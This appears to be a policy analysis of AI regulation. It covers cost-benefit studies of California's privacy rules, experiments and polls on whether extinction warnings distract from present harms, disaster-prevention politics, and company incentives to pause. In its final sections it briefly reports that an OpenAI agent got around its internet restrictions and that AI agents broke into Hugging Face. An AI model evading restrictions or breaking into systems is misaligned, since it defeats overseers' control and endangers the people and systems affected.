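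The benefits they priced all came from less cybercrime. They took the losses that Californians had reported to the FBI from seven kinds of crime, such as data breaches and ransomware, and projected them forward. On that projection, reported losses would reach $105.2 billion in 2036. Behnke and colleagues multiplied this by five, because only about a fifth of the victims of one ransomware group had gone to the authorities, and assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total:

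$105.2 billion × 5 × 12.6% = $66.3 billion

The 12.6% came from an IBM survey, in which data breaches cost that much more than average at organisations that often broke security regulations. This is weak evidence of what the rules would prevent, since these organisations may differ from others in many ways.

The California Chamber of Commerce hired two consultants to review the study. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, found that Behnke and colleagues had projected losses incorrectly, by dividing the total growth in losses by the number of years and compounding that simple average as if it were a yearly growth rate. For data breaches, this gave a rate of 66% a year instead of the correct 30%. Losses from breaches had risen about sixfold between 2016 and 2023, but at 66% a year they would have risen 35-fold. Correcting the rates lowers the projected losses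 for 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

The Chamber represents businesses that would bear the costs, but the error follows from the assessment's own formula. With the corrected losses and the other assumptions unchanged, the benefit in 2036 would be $5.8 billion, still far more than the roughly $460 million that Behnke and colleagues estimate the rules would cost each year late in the decade. The rules would break even that year if they prevented 1% of cybercrime losses, or 5% without the multiplication by five. Genest and Williams' conclusion that the rules would cause a net loss therefore depends on their other objections, such as doubts that audits prevent crime at all.

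The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its rules after public comments. It limited the duties on automated decisions to software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, and estimated that 5,233 businesses would have to comply. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) reports that the ten-year cost of the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Automated decisions account for $448 million, or 9%, of the lower figure.

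The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the agency had relaxed the rules and delayed some of them. The agency attributed the increase to the growing effect of the audits and risk assessments once they were fully in force. But the ten-year period had also moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, which added a year of very high projected losses and dropped a year of low ones. The benefit in the tenth year rose by 67%, almost exactly the mistaken growth rate for data breaches, so the agency seems to have kept the disputed method.

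The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* compares the final package with a less strict alternative that would cost $7.8 billion, $3 billion more than the package. The agency apparently updated its estimate for the rules it adopted but not for the alternatives. The comparison is therefore little help in deciding whether the rules should have been stricter.

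### What the discount rate did in California

Behnke and colleagues discounted their results for the whole state economy at the federal funds rate, the rate at which American banks lend to each other overnight. This is an odd choice for a study that runs to 2036, because the central bank changes the rate to control inflation. The rate was above 5% when the assessment appeared. It was not adjusted for inflation, but the prices in the economic model were, so applying it directly would discount future effects too heavily.

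The totals for direct costs and benefits seem to be undiscounted. If benefits grew at a constant annual rate from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66.3 billion in 2036, they would add up to about $190 billion, close to the published $186 billion.

Adding a discount rate wouldn't have changed the conclusion. Even if all $282 billion of the final benefits came in 2037, they would be worth $125 billion when discounted to 2025 at 7%, about 26 times the undiscounted costs. Correcting the growth rates cuts the 2036 benefit by 91%, while discounting at 7% for twelve years cuts a benefit by a little more than half.

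### The harms left in words

Behnke and colleagues wrote that "the vast majority of expected benefits" could not be quantified. They described these benefits over many pages but gave them no monetary value.

| Effect of the rules | Treatment in the assessment |
|---|---|
| Staff and auditors' time | Priced |
| Business losses from cybercrime | Priced |
| Discrimination in hiring, lending and housing | Described |
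| Stress and ill health caused by discrimination | Described |
| Anxiety after a data breach | Described |
| People's control over their personal data | Described |
| Changes in innovation and productivity | Described |

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) acknowledged in a summary form that it had no reliable information for putting a dollar value on the benefits to consumers. It could put one on cybercrime because the FBI had received 3.79 million complaints nationwide in five years, with losses attached to them. There is no comparable record of applicants rejected by biased software, many of whom never learn of the bias. Cybercrime and biased rejections are both happening now, so timing can't explain why the economists valued only cybercrime.

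Leaving discrimination out of its calculations affected how the agency could judge its own changes to the draft rules. The draft required businesses to evaluate their software for discrimination if they wanted to avoid offering an opt-out in certain cases, including some hiring decisions. Behnke and colleagues expected these evaluations to reduce bias in hiring. The agency later replaced this duty with a requirement that the software work for its purpose and not discriminate unlawfully. The final figures include businesses' savings from the narrower rules but not any increase in discrimination.

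Taken alone, the part on automated decisions has $448 million in costs and no priced benefits, so it would fail a strict comparison in money. Circular A-4, which doesn't bind California, suggests a break-even calculation for such cases. If each unfair decision costs a person $5,000, the rules would have to prevent about 90,000 of them over ten years to cover the $448 million, or fewer than two a year at each business. An official may find that plausible without knowing how many the rules would actually prevent.

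Genest and Williams also object that Behnke and colleagues left out the cost of running a separate process for people who opt out, and of any slowdown in the use of AI. They cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise output by 7%, which would be worth $400 billion a year to California by 2036. If the rules reduced that gain by 2.5%, the state would lose $10 billion a year. Genest and Williams give no evidence that the rules would have an effect of this size, so their figure is as speculative as the benefits they criticise.

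### Why catastrophic AI risk seldom gets a price

Estimating the expected cost of an AI catastrophe is even harder. Cybercrime has a long record of losses, but forecasters disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe. An agency that chose one of their estimates would have to defend it to every company that objected.

The benefits of prevention are also hard to observe afterwards. Suppose a testing rule cuts the chance of a catastrophe over ten years from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding one is 99% without the rule and 99.5% with it, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the rule works. California, by contrast, can compare future cybercrime losses with its forecast, even if other changes in crime make the comparison difficult.

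The law professor Michael Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that the main obstacle is how agencies decide what to work on. He points out that OIRA examines cost-benefit analyses only after an agency has proposed a rule. Agencies choose their projects under pressure from courts, Congress, the White House and interest groups, and no formal step requires them to look for the largest benefit. If an agency never proposes a rule on frontier AI, OIRA has nothing to review. Courts don't correct this, because they generally won't overturn a rule on the ground that the agency should have worked on something more valuable.

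Livermore traces the arrangement partly to an old belief that agencies regulate too eagerly. If they did, they would propose every rule within their powers, and OIRA would only have to remove the bad ones. But agencies are sometimes passive, and he argues that catastrophes are more likely to result from a failure to act than from a reckless rule. He accepts that the methods also have faults, including high discount rates and leaving future generations out of the cost of extinction. But he thinks better formulas would achieve little if agencies never applied them to these dangers.

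Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a review across the whole government to find worthwhile ways to reduce catastrophic risks, including research funding and new laws. OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to consider rules that looked likely to pass a cost-benefit test, and under Barack Obama, it had them look for old rules to revise. Livermore would also invite public comments and ask Congress for more staff, since the office is already overstretched.

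Such a review would make it harder to ignore a danger simply because no agency had taken it up. It would still require estimates of how much each measure reduces the risk, though a break-even calculation could sometimes replace a precise probability. It would also depend on the White House wanting to find new things to regulate, and since Executive Order 14192, agencies have been under instructions to identify existing regulations to repeal.

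These studies are also rare because legislatures can make AI rules without them. The executive orders behind OIRA's review apply to agencies, so Congress can pass an AI law without any cost-benefit analysis. California's privacy agency wrote its rules because a state law required it to. The European Commission does assess its own legislative proposals, and it published an impact assessment with its draft AI Act in 2021. But legislators added the special duties for the most capable general-purpose models during the negotiations, after the Commission had finished its assessment.

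### Whether cost-benefit review could block a frontier AI rule

If an American agency did propose a frontier AI rule, a weak cost-benefit analysis would probably not block it. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during OIRA's review and that OIRA returned fewer than 1%. Many analyses are short and mostly qualitative, and some agencies write them after deciding what the rule will say. Such analyses seldom give OIRA a reason to demand a weaker rule.

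Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", but they have usually accepted an agency's analysis if the agency gives a reason for each contested choice. Cass Sunstein, who also once led OIRA, has suggested that courts could uphold a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis even if the agency did not quantify the benefits. An AI catastrophe, like a financial crisis, would be rare and hard to predict, but regulators have much more evidence about financial crises because they can study past ones.

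Two changes since mid-2024 have made such a rule harder to issue. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency that relied on an old statute to regulate frontier AI would have less protection in court, regardless of its cost-benefit analysis. The other change is the requirement to offset costs. If frontier testing cost companies $100 million a year indefinitely, it would count as $1.4 billion at a 7% discount rate, and the agency would need to find matching savings. The order exempts rules on national security, which might cover tests of whether a model can help with weapons but probably not an audit of hiring software.

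The official discount rate did not determine California's rules, and the 2% rate applied to most federal final rules too briefly to have had much influence on AI policy. California is only one case, though, and a discount rate may have determined an AI rule elsewhere. This is most likely when companies pay immediately and the benefits come decades later, as with the $3 billion loss that is worth preventing at 3% but not at 7%. Supporters of frontier testing who expect a catastrophe within ten years want a rule whose benefits would come sooner, and for them the offset requirement is a much bigger obstacle than the return to 7%.

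## Experiments and surveys on how people weigh present and future AI harms

Official cost-benefit studies don't put a price on most AI harms, so they are little help in working out which ones the public would want tackled first. Researchers have asked people directly. Some have also tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about biased decisions or lost jobs, which is one step in the distraction claim.

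### Three experiments with news headlines

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in studies. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

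In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not tone.

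Participants then answered up to three questions about various harms: how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be if they happened. The February experiment included only the capability question, which was worded as how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people's answers mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in May and used all three questions in June.

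The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
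| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction made people slightly more convinced that AI could cause it. Most of the readers' ratings of immediate harm rose or barely changed, though they should have fallen if the readers had been distracted. Hoes and Gilardi therefore reject the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from immediate harms.

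The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May. It looked like a clear effect before the correction, but afterwards it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (P = 0.051). The correction is reasonable because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of those would appear significant by chance without a correction. In June the same rating rose by 0.11, with a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could still be due to chance.

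The article's title therefore slightly overstates its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe more carefully as showing no consistent evidence of distraction. A large effect is hard to reconcile with the data, but a small one remains possible, especially in Britain, since half the participants in May were British but none of those in June were.

The June participants also thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. That fits the capability and likelihood ratings, but participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same.

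It is odd to give human extinction the same impact score as biased decisions. The ten-point scale may be the cause, because someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can score extinction only one point higher.

The likelihood ratings also don't show whether people doubted the catastrophe would happen or expected it later. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone in 2045 and someone who thinks it never will should both rate it as unlikely in the next ten years.

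### What the headlines could not test

Participants answered soon after reading five headlines, so their answers can't show the effect of years of alarming news. The comparison with people who read nothing measured reactions to an extra story on extinction, so it also leaves out one way distraction might work. An editor with room for one AI story may run the one about extinction and drop the one about hiring software, which readers then never see.

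Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas a regulator with $100 million has to spend less on some harms to spend more on others. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank harms and say whether they supported AI policies, but the main text of their article doesn't report the effects on those answers. They also didn't study legislators, journalists or foundations, whose attention matters more to policy than the average reader's.

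*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, makes the same distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The June experiment repeated the earlier ones with new participants, which makes the results more reliable, though the same two researchers ran all three.

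### Searches, followers and grants after the pause letter

Warnings about extinction became much more common in spring 2023, with the pause letter and the extinction statement. If they drew attention away from present harms, signs of this might have appeared in what people searched for, whom they followed and which organisations received money.

Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after that spring than in the months before it, while searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell. But overall interest in AI was growing, which may have hidden a distraction effect. A simple regression on search data from January 2022 onwards was meant to account for this growth. It covered 14 topics, including present harms and the people and organisations that campaign against them.

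Interest in existential risk had no detectable effect on searches for ten of the topics. It was associated with more searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and with fewer for "copyright" and "AI ethics". The largest effect was modest. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for Bender rose by 0.4 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. The copyright figure is hard to interpret because most copyright disputes have nothing to do with AI. The method also assumes that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search, an assumption that is unlikely to hold in a year with so much AI news.

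Prominent critics of AI's present harms seem to have gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, each had a sudden jump in followers at about that time.

Funding did not fall either. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, which raised its yearly support from about $333,000 to $550,000. It also increased its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work focused on present harms.

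This evidence is early and none of it is experimental. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on the August 2023 grants before the warnings. Nobody knows how much the same groups would have received without the warnings. The figures are evidence against a sudden loss of money or interest in 2023, but they don't rule out a slower one.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. If few people looked up extinction, the warnings can't have drawn much public attention away from anything else. They also don't seem to have made people curious about regulation, which weakens the hope that fear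 of catastrophe would build support for rules on all AI harms.

### How the question changes the ranking

In many polls, people can express concern about both present and future AI harms without ranking them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the exact wording of the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. The gap may come from the different populations or dates. In either poll, someone could agree with the statement and still want bias dealt with first.

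In October 2025, Trippenbach and his colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, and they take the danger of extinction seriously.

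Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This order doesn't match the division between present and future harms. Weapons of mass destruction built with AI are a future harm, yet that theme ranked above two about harms that many people already experience. The top theme also concerns the future, since American unemployment was only about 4% and much of the worry was about jobs that AI might take later. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth, and preference for stories they can relate to themselves. The test wasn't designed to distinguish these explanations from a simpler one, that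 people found the extinction messages hard to believe.

The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, people picked mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst.

When people could express several worries, the ranking of themes nearly disappeared. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI, the theme that came last in the contest between messages, at a similar level, around 60% across various polls.

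Another forced choice produced a very different result. Asked to pick three AI priorities for their government, Australians most often chose preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes". At least a quarter also picked each of several other aims, including preventing human extinction, reducing job losses and making companies liable for harm. The Australian question was about what a government should do, whereas the American test was about what would move a person to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Someone with that attitude could find a message about jobs compelling and still want the government to focus on catastrophe. The phrase "dangerous and catastrophic" is also broad enough that people who don't expect extinction could choose it.

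| Who answered | What they had to choose | What came first | Where extinction came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,063 Americans, October 2025 | The most compelling message | Jobs | Last of six themes |
| Australians | Three priorities for government | Dangerous and catastrophic outcomes | Lower, but chosen by at least a quarter |
| 3,718 AI researchers, mid-2024 | Their one greatest worry, in their own words | Malicious use (10.6%) | 3.4% |

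### What AI researchers worry about most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had written recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 completed surveys from June and July 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The most common worries after malicious use were misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

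O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3.4% for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that such risks receive. But with so many categories, almost every worry gets a small share. Bias got only 4.5% and privacy 4.0%, and few people would conclude that researchers consider those unimportant.

The total for catastrophe also depends on how the answers are sorted. O'Donovan and colleagues used separate categories for existential risk (3.4%), "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to 12%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one category, which would put catastrophe above malicious use. The familiar present harms of misinformation, jobs, bias, privacy and inequality add up to about 28%. Present harms are still well ahead, but by a little over two to one, a much smaller lead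 than when existential risk is counted alone.

The survey also provides evidence on whether concern about advanced AI distracts from present harms. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). They were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). If concern about advanced AI displaced concern about present harms, they should have been less likely to name privacy. These are only correlations, and very few people made each choice.

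O'Donovan and colleagues object to an earlier survey by AI Impacts, which asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues think the question hides how uncertain researchers are and doesn't let them describe the risk differently. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, replies that people underrate its method because of misunderstandings.

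The two sets of results are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a near certainty of misuse may name misuse as her greatest worry. In the AI Impacts survey, more than half the researchers also thought that misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control each deserved substantial or extreme concern. Neither survey measures how researchers would divide a budget among these risks.

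Saeri and colleagues came closer by making their panel of experts name the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most. If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% of them would have named each risk. They most often named AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Here too the top concerns included both catastrophic and familiar dangers, and not much more than a quarter of the panel named any single risk.

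This ranking also depended on the question asked. Relying too much on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth in their severity ratings, possibly because they rated severity only for risks in their own fields but could name any risk as a concern.

The evidence on officials is older. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, before the 2026 warnings that gave specific dates. Local officials are also more likely to buy AI software than to decide how frontier models are tested.

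### Voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher

Polls from 2026 suggest that whether people believe AI is dangerous has little to do with whether they treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue.

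By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is around 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so the two groups may not differ. Most of the voters who put AI in their top two did not think extinction likely, and presumably had other harms in mind.

Far more people named AI as a concern in a poll that asked a different question. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it above immigration and energy security. Part of the gap with Jain's 6% is probably because the American poll limited respondents to two issues, and part because the Public First poll included 14 other countries. Respondents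 who chose "AI development" could also have been concerned about anything from lost jobs to extinction.

The American voters may have expected extinction in the distant future, doubted that politicians could prevent it, or answered without much thought. The question as Jain reports it gives no date, so the answers don't show which explanation is right. None of these pollsters ran a better test, which would tell some people that a disaster would come in 2030 and others that the same disaster, equally likely, would come in 2060.

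Ordinary discounting is an unlikely explanation, though. At 7% a year, a death fifty years from now counts for about 3% of a death today, so losing 8 billion people then would still count as much as about 270 million deaths now. Even at this steep rate, a voter who really thought such a loss was likely would have put AI near the top of her list.

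## Studies of the time scales that institutions reward

Voters who think AI could end humanity but rank other issues higher give politicians little reason to act on the danger. Political scientists have studied a similar problem with floods, fires and storms. Governments spend little before these disasters, even though doing so saves far more than it costs.

### Elected officials and visible disasters

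In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which compensates people after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. They compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national swings, so a county's usual politics can't explain the results.

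| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Spending per person before the 1988 election | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| Spending per person before the 2004 election | $68.18 | $3.55 |
| Effect on votes for the president's party | One extra vote per $27,000 | No detectable gain |
| Future damage avoided per dollar | None detectable | About $15 |

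The $15 is a present value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. They assumed that the benefit recurs in later cycles but shrinks as flood walls and other works depreciate by 6% a year, and they discounted it at 4%. At a 7% discount rate, the present value would still be about $11. Preparedness would stop paying for itself only at a rate of around 60% a year, so no rate that economists defend can justify the neglect. The next dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average one, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

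Despite their paper's title, Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters are short-sighted in the ordinary sense. Relief paid in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief paid over three years. This shows that voters don't forget quickly, though it doesn't measure how they value future benefits. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved credit is probably not the main reason they ignored them either.

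The form of the spending mattered more. Only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's lost crops, won votes. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won none, even though it came just as soon after the disaster. Almost all preparedness spending also went to shared projects, and the 0.4% that went to individuals was too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

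Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% preferred relief. Participants also judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention improved a governor's standing 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

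Gilens and colleagues looked for the same preference in real votes. Of the 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures put to voters, nine passed (82%), compared with 75% of legislature-proposed referendums on all subjects. About eight would have passed at that average rate, so the result shows only that prevention is no less popular than other causes. Kim's *Prevention or Relief?* also found no evidence that people prefer relief, in a smaller experiment with 397 people.

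Both sets of findings can be right, because Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent. Real voters hear about relief on the news after a hurricane but seldom hear about a flood wall that held. Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't reward larger preparedness projects either, but their study had no data on news coverage, and an expensive project can still go unreported. Legislators may add to the problem by misjudging the public. According to The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, they typically assume that people care more about relief, which gives them little reason to publicise prevention.

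Support for prevention may also depend on how recently a disaster occurred. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, after the pandemic had faded from the news, support for more spending on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the fall for relief. Prevention still came first by a wide margin.

This evidence helps explain why politicians can neglect both present and long-term harms from AI. An applicant rejected by biased software gets the same email as one rejected fairly, and she receives no cheque when an audit corrects the software. Thousands of such losses can build up without a single event for a reporter to cover. A mass-casualty attack that testing prevents is even harder to see. If such an attack has a 1% chance of happening in a decade, it has about a 0.4% chance in a four-year term, so a president who ignores the risk will almost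 certainly leave office without an attack having occurred.

By Healy and Malhotra's estimate, the regulator's $100 million would win about 3,700 votes if the government spent it on disaster relief. Spending it on hiring audits or frontier tests would probably win none, since neither gives people money directly. The audits' benefits would begin this year, so delay does not explain their lack of political reward. Either programme could win votes if a visible event, such as a lawsuit by a rejected applicant or a break-in by AI agents, drew voters' attention.

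### AI companies and the cost of waiting

AI companies don't face elections, and their investors can be very patient. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must file before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that revenue grew 1,300% in a year and cites estimates that the shares would value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, roughly 46 to 61 times its annual revenue at the first-half pace. Investors would pay that much only if they were counting on profits many years away.

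But the price of a share reflects only the harm that shareholders will pay for. At $10 million a life, an attack that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, at least five times the company's estimated value, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested. A company can therefore plan decades ahead and still ignore most of the harm from a catastrophe. The share price also leaves out the harm from biased decisions when people don't know that software has wronged them, because they won't sue.

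Large fixed costs make delay more expensive. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which Anthropic expects in December. Anthropic would presumably owe the money even if it left the machines idle. The New Republic puts its total computing commitments at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which it can't cancel. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. However, the company is not short of cash. Mowshowitz attributes its reported half-year loss of $80.7 billion to an accounting effect of its own rising value, and notes that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more than they used.

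Competition matters more than either. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and each expects to earn $50 billion. If one waits six months for further safety tests and the other doesn't, it loses $30 billion of its sales to the rival. If both wait, neither loses customers. Each would accept a delay that applied to both, but each earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does. This is true at any discount rate, so a company that cared about the year 2100 as much as next year would face the same pressure.

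### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how this pressure can affect a voluntary promise. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Such a promise requires little sacrifice while the threshold is years away, but much more once a valuable model is close to crossing it.

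In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the RAND Corporation had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

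Thresholds were difficult to apply partly because the evidence took so long to gather. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A regulator who waited for such evidence would always be judging an older model than the one on sale.

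Elsewhere, Anthropic representatives spoke more openly about rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

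The change left some constraints in place. Anthropic now has to publish safety goals, grade its own progress towards them, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. But it calls the new goals "nonbinding" and can rewrite the policy itself. The July version was the fourth revision since February. Anthropic says the old policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

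### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some work in 2026. OpenAI reports in "Path to Astra" (2026) that it paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of such training until 28 August. Anthropic reports in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (2026) that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more training and testing after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (2026) adds that the company gave up a public release planned for October.

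These decisions are evidence against the simplest view of company incentives, that no firm would ever delay a product. But most of them followed an incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, much as government relief spending follows a flood. The delays whose length is known lasted weeks. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, within a week of restarting the large training run.

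Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make models more reliable. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the Hugging Face agents could have caused a catastrophe had they been more capable.

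Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would need government support, because some agreements between competitors to slow down are legally difficult. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This fits the example of the two companies that would wait only if neither could go ahead.

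The communications scholar David Karpf doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race whose pace he wants to set. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. He also objects to Amodei comparing the outside evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them.

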